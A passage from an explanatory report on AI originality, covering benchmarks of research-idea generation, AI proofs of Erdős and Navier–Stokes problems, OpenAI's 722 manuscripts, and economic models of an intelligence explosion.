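Success would be very strong evidence of invention, although the model would already have some of the ideas it needed. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and the curved geometry he needed was decades old. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so the model might be too weak at reasoning to do any physics.

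Nobody appears to have passed this test. The closest result from 2026 comes from *talkie*, a model with 13 billion parameters that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on English text from before 1931. When they showed it a few examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, it could sometimes write new programs, but these were mostly single lines or small changes to the examples. The model was learning from examples rather than inventing, but it can't have been recalling Python. Such models need careful checking, because misdated documents and modern introductions can bring later knowledge into old text.

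### Guessing next month's papers

An ordinary model's training also stops at some date, so later research can serve as the unseen discovery. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) used 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026 that had each topped Hugging Face's daily list. The 87 exclude any paper that the models recognised from its title.

A model's chance of hitting on one particular paper's idea is much too small to measure by asking it again and again. The researchers measured how much help it needed instead, in a game like Twenty Questions. The model writes a multiple-choice question about the idea and gives each answer a probability. A guide, another model that has seen a summary of the paper, picks an answer. If the model had given that answer a probability of p, it pays this many bits:

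cost = −log₂ p

An answer to which the model assigned a probability of 50% counts as one bit, and one to which it assigned 12.5% counts as three. When the model submits an idea, a judge decides whether it matches the paper's central object and mechanism, and an idea that the judge accepts only some of the time adds more bits. If the model sampled answers from its own probabilities without guidance, it could still choose the same ones by chance, so a total of K bits means that its chance of reaching the idea unaided is at least 2^(−K).

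One target was SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. Claude Fable 5 had used 11.9 bits by the time it found the research field, 32.8 when it reached the idea of a reusable skill library, and 62.0 when it found the part still missing, a structure that relates the skills to each other. The judge accepted the idea at 64.1 bits.

Claude Fable 5.1 needed 69.9 bits per paper to cover half of the 87 papers, Claude Opus 5 needed 70.4, GPT-6 Astra 71.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.3 102.4. Seventy bits corresponds to a chance of about one in 10²¹, but few people could predict a particular future paper either. All the participants were models, so there is no human figure for comparison. The probability is also a lower limit, which a cleverer guide could raise. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the number of bits as a threshold that models must reach before they can produce good ideas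 by themselves.

In its successful runs, Opus 5 used an average of 72.2 bits, 43.7 of them to find missing keywords. Nearly half of the keyword bits came from cases in which none of its suggestions was right and it needed help with the first two letters. The models could narrow down a topic with few bits, but their first guesses usually missed the specific concept that made the paper new.

Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. On a separate set of 40 papers with a looser standard for a match, the median number of bits Opus 5 needed rose from 45.0 to 54.6 at its highest effort setting. Better training lowered the number from 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3, although both were built on the same base model. So this kind of ability can still change after a model's initial training on text.

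### Too many similar ideas

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues, tested how varied models' answers are, using thousands of real open-ended requests. It found that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. When 25 models each wrote a metaphor about time 50 times, most of the answers described time as a river or a weaver.

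In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were distinct.

However, different models aren't interchangeable. In *Priced Guidance*, an equal mixture of Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Astra covered half the papers at 55.8 bits. That is 14.1 fewer than the best single model needed, and it raises the lower limit on the probability about 18,000 times. Splitting the attempts equally among three models adds at most 1.6 bits compared with using the best model for each paper, so the reduction comes from different models doing well on different papers. Mixing two runs of Opus 5 reduced the total by only 2.2 bits on the smaller set of papers. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) likewise found that no single model covered the range of good answers in a test of finding unusual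 connections between people, genes or chemicals.

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the sameness to the prompt. Researchers usually tell a model as much about a problem as they can, which may steer it towards the standard approach. Xu and Zou's team instead gave the model only a vague summary while it came up with an idea, and the full description when it wrote the code. They tested five open-weight models on 12 scientific tasks, such as analysing gene activity and planning spacecraft routes, collecting 112 proposals from each model on each task.

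They define creativity as a product of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

creativity = originality × usefulness × non-obviousness

The test counts an idea as original if the model rarely proposes it again, so an original idea may not be new to science. It measures usefulness by running the code. Another model rates how predictable the idea's success was from existing knowledge.

| What the model saw while thinking of ideas | Creativity of the top 1% | Usefulness of the top 1% | Average originality | Average non-obviousness |
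|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague summary | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.955 | 0.713 |
| Full description | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.926 | 0.609 |

Both rows use the same instructions, so the difference comes from withholding information. The ideas became less obvious, and the best ones were at least as useful, though the gain in usefulness is about the size of the standard error and could be chance. Withholding information seems to add variety in much the same way as MetaMuse's random words did, and people had to set up both methods.

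### What happens when someone tries the ideas

In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, which involved more than 100 language researchers, reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but a novel idea can still be a bad one. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested whether the ideas worked. Each of 43 researchers was assigned an idea written by a model or a human expert, spent over 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers.

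The scores of the model's ideas fell much more than those of the human ideas, on novelty and excitement as well as effectiveness. The model's advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The size of that lead is uncertain because there were only 43 projects. The fall in the scores is a firmer result, and it means that studies which only ask experts to read ideas probably overrate the models' ideas. The model was from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

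*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found a similar gap in agents that tested their own ideas. The agents worked on 10 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, each with between 877 and 3,747 solutions published by people. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 had eight runs per competition, with up to ten working solutions in each run. GPT-5 also judged how much each solution differed from the closest human ones, on a scale from 0 to 4.

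The agent's solutions averaged 1.42 for novelty, compared with 0.74 for human solutions of gold-medal standard, but only 17 of its 80 runs would have won any medal. The smaller Qwen3-32B would have won medals less often, and its novelty score of 0.84 was not significantly different from that of the gold-medal human solutions.

A high novelty score might just mean that a solution is irrelevant to the problem. To check this, Bhushan and colleagues scored sensible solutions to the wrong competition. These averaged 2.39, higher than the agent's score, so the agent was at least more on topic. The comparison with people is still a little unfair. The medal-standard solutions date from after each competition had ended, when everyone could see what had worked, and they naturally resemble other good solutions, while the agent's score includes its failures.

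Among the human winners, average novelty rose from 0.29 for bronze to 0.52 for silver and 0.74 for gold. For the agents, changes in novelty from one solution to the next barely predicted whether performance would improve. The agents kept refining the same approach after 87% of the 92 solutions that were among the most novel and least useful, and the median improvement was zero. In a competition to identify diseases in cassava leaves, GPT-5 found a very unusual approach by its fourth solution and then got the same accuracy six times in a row.

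GPT-5 dates from 2025, and these agents might have done better with a harness that told them when to start again. Xu and colleagues trained a model on 40,733 earlier proposals and their results to predict which new proposals are worth running. Discarding the half of a new batch that the model rated lowest kept 82% of the most useful 5%, while discarding half at random would keep about 50%. Models that were only prompted to rate the proposals did much worse, even when they were given a few earlier results. But the 40,733 examples came from the same 12 tasks, so a model can be trained this way only after someone has run a great many experiments on the problem.

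## Open problems and research papers: the strongest evidence of originality

The best evidence that AI systems already innovate comes from open mathematical problems. Unlike the answers to an ordinary benchmark, a solution that nobody had found can't have been in the training data. The method may have been, since some open problems can be solved with a known technique that nobody had tried on them.

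Sometimes a problem is listed as open only because whoever keeps the list doesn't know the answer. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found solutions in published papers, which was useful but wasn't invention.

In a 2026 lecture, Terence Tao pointed out other weaknesses in this kind of evidence. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often don't disclose the cost, and mathematicians may have steered the model. Adamczewski and Bloom set out to measure the ability under controlled conditions in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

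### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI systems had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He therefore picked 68 problems he thought were especially interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

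To solve a problem, a model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no human help or internet access, but it could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost about $10,000 each if you include the failures, which seems cheap for results of this quality.

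The score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved five problems at least once.

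| Problem | Question | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can a set's numbers be if all its subsets have different sums? | Conjecture disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network that is very close to two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | Conjecture disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How few primes can divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Conjecture proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
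| 548 | How many connections force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast can networks grow while avoiding a fixed pattern? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. Some problems were easy for it, but most were apparently too hard at these budgets, so an average success rate is a poor guide to its chances on any particular problem.

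Astra's four proofs for problem 126 used three different arguments, which counts against it reproducing one memorised proof. The arguments also gave bounds of different strengths, as you might expect from a search that tried different approaches.

### A proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture

Problem 548 is a good case for judging originality because the proof is short. A tree is a connected network with no loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 connections contains every tree with k points, as long as n is at least k. A network with 10 points and 11 connections, for example, should contain both four-point trees, the chain and the three-armed star. The result is easy to prove for networks with twice as many connections, and mathematicians had proved the full conjecture in many special cases.

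Astra's proof counts all possible pairs of a certain kind in two ways. Each pair consists of an ordering of all the network's points, v₁ to vₙ, and a marked point, vⱼ, that has a connection to v₁.

1. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and each time it offers as many choices of marked point as it has connections. If the network has m connections, adding up every point's connections gives 2m, because each connection has two ends. The number of pairs is therefore exactly 2m(n − 1)!.
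2. Take any tree T with k points and choose one of them as its root. Call a pair good if the points from v₁ to vⱼ contain a copy of T with its root at v₁, and let C(T) be the number of good pairs. An inductive argument shows that at most (k − 2)n! pairs are not good, so 2m(n − 1)! ≤ C(T) + (k − 2)n!.
3. If the network doesn't contain T, then C(T) = 0. Dividing by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n, so the network has at most (k − 2)n/2 connections. Any network with more must contain T.

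Step 2 is easy to see when T is a star with its root at the centre. The star has k − 1 arms, so a pair is good once v₁ has at least k − 1 neighbours among the points up to vⱼ. In any ordering, only the first k − 2 neighbours of v₁ can give bad pairs. For other trees, some orderings have more bad pairs, and the bound holds only on average over all n! orderings.

Counting in two ways and induction are standard tools in combinatorics. The new part seems to be the choice of which pairs to count, which makes the induction work for every tree at once. Apparently nobody had spotted this in 64 years. In Boden's terms, the proof explores a known space rather than changing it, but a mathematician who found it would certainly get credit for an original idea.

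Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", but they describe their summaries as placeholders until experts prepare proper papers. The proof of problem 571, which Bloom considers the most difficult of the five, is much harder to assess. Nobody has yet worked out how it relates to the extensive earlier research on the problem.

### Borrowing from other fields

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 may be better evidence of a new idea. Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane grows only slightly faster than n. According to Quanta Magazine, the disproof used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had led to solutions to other important problems. Such reuse is one of Gangloff's signs of a valuable new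 concept, though here the new thing was a connection between existing fields. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, was impressed.

Experts had more mixed reactions to the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August. Some told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.

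One of the ten extended work by Henry Yuen, who in 2016 had proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says the new proof starts where his paper left off. It overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques "probably known, in some collective fashion, to operator theorists and functional analysts". GPT-5.5 had made little progress on the same problem a month earlier.

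Combining a quantum computing paper with methods from another field is a real contribution, and a model that has read widely in both fields is well placed to make it. This kind of originality also depends on people having developed those methods, and a model that had read only Yuen's paper would have had a much harder job.

Other models could prove at least one of the August results once they knew what to aim for. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes a report that both Sol and Fable had since proved that nonsofic groups exist, using only their chat interfaces. This suggests that part of the difficulty was choosing a problem that was ready to be solved. It may also reflect the value of knowing that a proof exists, which helped AlphaEvolve a great deal with Nikodym sets.

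### The Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a much more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with some part of the fluid speeding up without limit. OpenAI's agents found that it can. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that gets thinner and faster, reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

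OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people directed the search. After hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, staff set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. About 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved more agents to it and gave them the Euler solution. They collected the best insights from each group and passed them to the others.

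The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached its solution about 88 hours after the effort began. Work on this one problem used about 130 billion output tokens. The instructions staff gave later in the search drew on the agents' partial results, so it would be wrong to credit staff with the proof. But staff did choose the problem, decide when to concentrate on it and manage the exchange of ideas between groups.

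The method also had an important human source. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. They built an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combined them into a solution that breaks down. But the combined force wasn't smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. OpenAI's agents appear to have added the step of getting a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

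This was still a very hard step, since experts who knew the strategy hadn't managed it. But it was the last step on a route other people had opened, and according to the mathematician Martin Hairer, everyone agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems. They announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI did, and Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to train its models. The two teams proved different results about the Euler equations, which makes direct copying less likely but doesn't settle whether OpenAI's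 models learned a useful idea from the pair's work.

Astra translated the proof into Lean in another 17 hours, and Lean accepted it, which is strong evidence that the proof is correct. Human checking was slower. In September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

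In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the AI's proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". If it contains a new concept, people will have to find that concept before they can use it elsewhere.

Tao worried about the episode's effect on open science. In a comment quoted by Willison, he said that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising directions. That could also hurt AI systems, because the Navier–Stokes proof built on the kind of published strategy that researchers might start keeping to themselves.

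### The 722 manuscripts

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed OpenAI's claims four days later. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234, or roughly 6% of those posed) and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

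The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. So most of these results needed far less computing than the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes. Only 21% were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs, which a search for good examples, like AlphaEvolve's, can't produce.

Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues reasonably consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics, but four days is very little time to find mistakes in hundreds of long papers. More mistakes may well turn up among the results that Lean hasn't checked.

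Lean also can't tell whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem, and nobody had yet confirmed that the statements match the problems across the whole collection. Some of the papers are too badly written for a person to check easily. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, has not endorsed the findings.

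The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver along the edge of the strip. The new paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none of the zeros in the strip has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip.

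This result is unusually well checked. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Lean's standard definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the intended claim. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for it.

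The ideas in the proof look less revolutionary than the result. The proof includes a new sieve, a technique for counting primes and similar numbers, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Even so, the number theorist Frank Calegari said that no one had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Expert reactions suggest that combining known methods can take a system much further than most mathematicians expected.

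OpenAI says the zeta result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it isn't typical of the release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that people edited the paper for readability. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model had on most of the others.

Some claims depend on others. One paper addresses whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers, but they couldn't extend the argument to fractions because they had no suitable way to define the whole numbers within them. The model's proof doesn't need such a definition, which would be an interesting change of approach. However, it relies on two other unconfirmed papers from the same release.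 If each of the three had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have a 73% chance.

The release did well on problems that Bloom had selected beforehand. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Progress was therefore very fast, though outsiders can't compare the methods or budgets.

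### Research without a fixed question

All of these systems worked on questions that people had already asked. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. They quote Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them.

People can give agents more open-ended questions in AI research, but the results so far are much weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that carrying out experiments is easier for agents than producing research that experts accept.

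The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, chooses more of its own questions. It proposes ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers by the second version to a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. People had set the general topic and picked the three papers from a larger batch. Workshops also accept a much higher share of papers than the main conference does, and Sakana thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The judgement of human reviewers counts in the system's favour, but passing a workshop's review is weak evidence of an important new idea. The models of 2026 may do considerably better.

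Outside mathematics and computing, it can be hard to tell what an AI system contributed. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had chosen the question and done much of the groundwork before Claude was involved. Claude could still have made the decisive connection, or it could have restated something the group already knew. A Lean check can't settle this dispute, because people can agree that the enzyme system is real and still disagree about who had the idea.

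## Whether copying, specialising and inventing add up to an intelligence explosion

An AI system that can solve open mathematical problems might also find better ways to build AI systems. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Marcus quotes the passage at length in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* and argues that no such explosion has happened yet.

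"Unquestionably" is too strong, because although a machine that designs machines better than people do may well produce a better successor, the next improvement could be much harder to find. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, compares machine design to chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the old rules for understanding the world would then stop working. He called this the singularity. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, he was inspired by von Neumann's remark that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in human history.

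In August 2026, several leading AI developers said the singularity had arrived. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is a much easier standard to meet than Good's or Vinge's. AlphaEvolve had arguably already met it by cutting the training time of language models by 1%, a result mentioned in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

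### More copies and better copies

Good's argument needs a machine far beyond any person. A more recent version needs only an AI system that can do a researcher's job about as well as a person, because a company could then run a great many copies of it. Whitfill and Wu express the number of copies like this:

copies = A × K ÷ c

Here A is the efficiency of the software, K is the computing power available for inference, and c is the computing power that one copy needed when A was 1. With K fixed, the number of copies grows only when the software gets more efficient. A company that can run 100,000 copies can run 200,000 if it doubles A.

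Each copy might also do more than one person's work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, says that today's AI systems work at about 10 times human speed and never stop for nights or weekends, so an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much each week as a human one. If the human works 40 of the week's 168 hours, the figure is 42. At that rate, 100,000 copies would do the work of 4.2 million people.

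But this is growth in the amount of work, which Whitfill and Wu explicitly distinguish from growth in intelligence. In their model, explosive growth in A means explosive growth in the number of AI researchers. Those researchers also become explosively more intelligent only if intelligence keeps rising without limit as training gets more effective.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies a better model is worth. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one extra point is worth 16% to 35% more copies. A 16-point improvement, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, would then be worth between 11 and about 120 times as many copies. The range is wide because the estimate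 combines two studies with different tasks and models.

Any such exchange rate also holds only if enough copies can make up for a lack of ability, which isn't always true. For example, another thousand attempts might not have helped Astra much with the Erdős problems it repeatedly failed to solve.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats better technology as having two separate effects. Better technology lets a given amount of computing power do more AI research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. By Amdahl's law, that share limits how much extra copies can speed up the research, but more capable copies could reduce the share.

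### The standard model of the feedback loop

In Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gets by putting its intelligence into improving itself. Economists have a simple model of research that makes this question more precise:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ ÷ A^β

L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.6, doubling the labour makes progress about 52% faster. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves. With β at 0.5, doubling A makes progress about 29% slower if labour stays the same.

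If people do all the research, progress slows unless the companies keep hiring. Now suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware. The number of copies is proportional to A, so L is too, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the benefit of adding researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of the research. Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β − λ). With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, this factor is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If β is 0.75 instead, the factor is 2^0.15, or about 1.11, so each doubling takes about 11% longer.

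The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and keeps λ at 0.6.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 15.3 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 8.3 years |
| Time for twenty doublings (about a million times) | 5.6 years | 10 years | 32 years |

Ten doublings in 8.3 years would still be very fast progress by the standards of most technologies, even though it is slowing down.

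Copying, specialising and inventing each affect a different part of this model. Copying supplies the labour. Specialisation raises λ if it stops researchers from duplicating each other's work, which the early orchestrators often failed to do. Better invention would let researchers make more progress with the same labour, but it prevents a slowdown only if it improves as fast as the remaining ideas get harder.

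Nobody has measured λ and β well, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If research effort and A both grow steadily, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, which gives a ratio of 1, on the border between speeding up and slowing down. Published estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier range from 2.5 to 10 times a year, which would put the ratio between 0.8 and 2.1.

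This uncertainty helps explain why people draw different conclusions from similar evidence. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI progress could keep accelerating without more hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, extends the argument by modelling the initial speed-up and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho also surveyed the evidence in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu report the survey's conclusion as cautious: the returns might be high enough, but the evidence is imperfect and varies from one field to another.

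If λ is larger than β, the formula predicts infinite growth at a definite date. In the β = 0.5 column, all the doublings would happen within about 7.5 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can't happen unless the time for one trip round the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. If each successor takes two months to train, every generation might bring a bigger gain than the last, which is faster than exponential growth, but only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, so the total gain stays finite. The infinity is best treated as a sign that the model has left something out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the feedback delay from the start, measured from an improvement in capability to the resulting speed-up in research.

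### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas on expensive hardware, but the simple model assumes that adding researchers is enough. If a company already uses all its processors for experiments, another million researchers can propose experiments but can't run them.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, labour can substitute for computing power, for instance because researchers choose their experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, each input is of limited use without the other. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and computing power stays fixed:

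| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

In the last column, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers at most doubles the research effort. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as the software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a negative β would produce an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers.

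One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power can substitute for researchers, comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more computing power per researcher. They did, and this comparison gives a σ of 2.58.

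But frontier models also grew enormously, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. This analysis all but rules out an explosion, while the one based on raw computing power makes it possible, and both are reasonable ways to analyse the data.

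The data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI in 2024 used about nine times as much computing power on experiments as on final training runs. An error that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make both wrong.

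Eth and Davidson reply to the compute objection that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a test needs half as much, a company can run twice as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same improvements also make the frontier model more powerful. If researchers have to test their ideas near the frontier, their experiments must get bigger too, and the company can't run any more of them than before. This limit would matter less if AI systems became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

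Training the final model may also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much algorithmic progress helps mainly at large scale. In their most extreme example, the computing power available for training caps a model's capability, and better algorithms can only raise capability to that cap. In that case, a company that automated its research would make rapid gains at first, then stall until it got more hardware.

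A proper experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but admit it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Chips, factories and robots

Hardware can also grow in the long run, because more capable AI systems bring in more money, which pays for more chips and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a separate feedback loop, and they expect such loops to be slower than the one in software. The loop is already visible inside AI companies, but not yet in most of the economy. In one survey they cite, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

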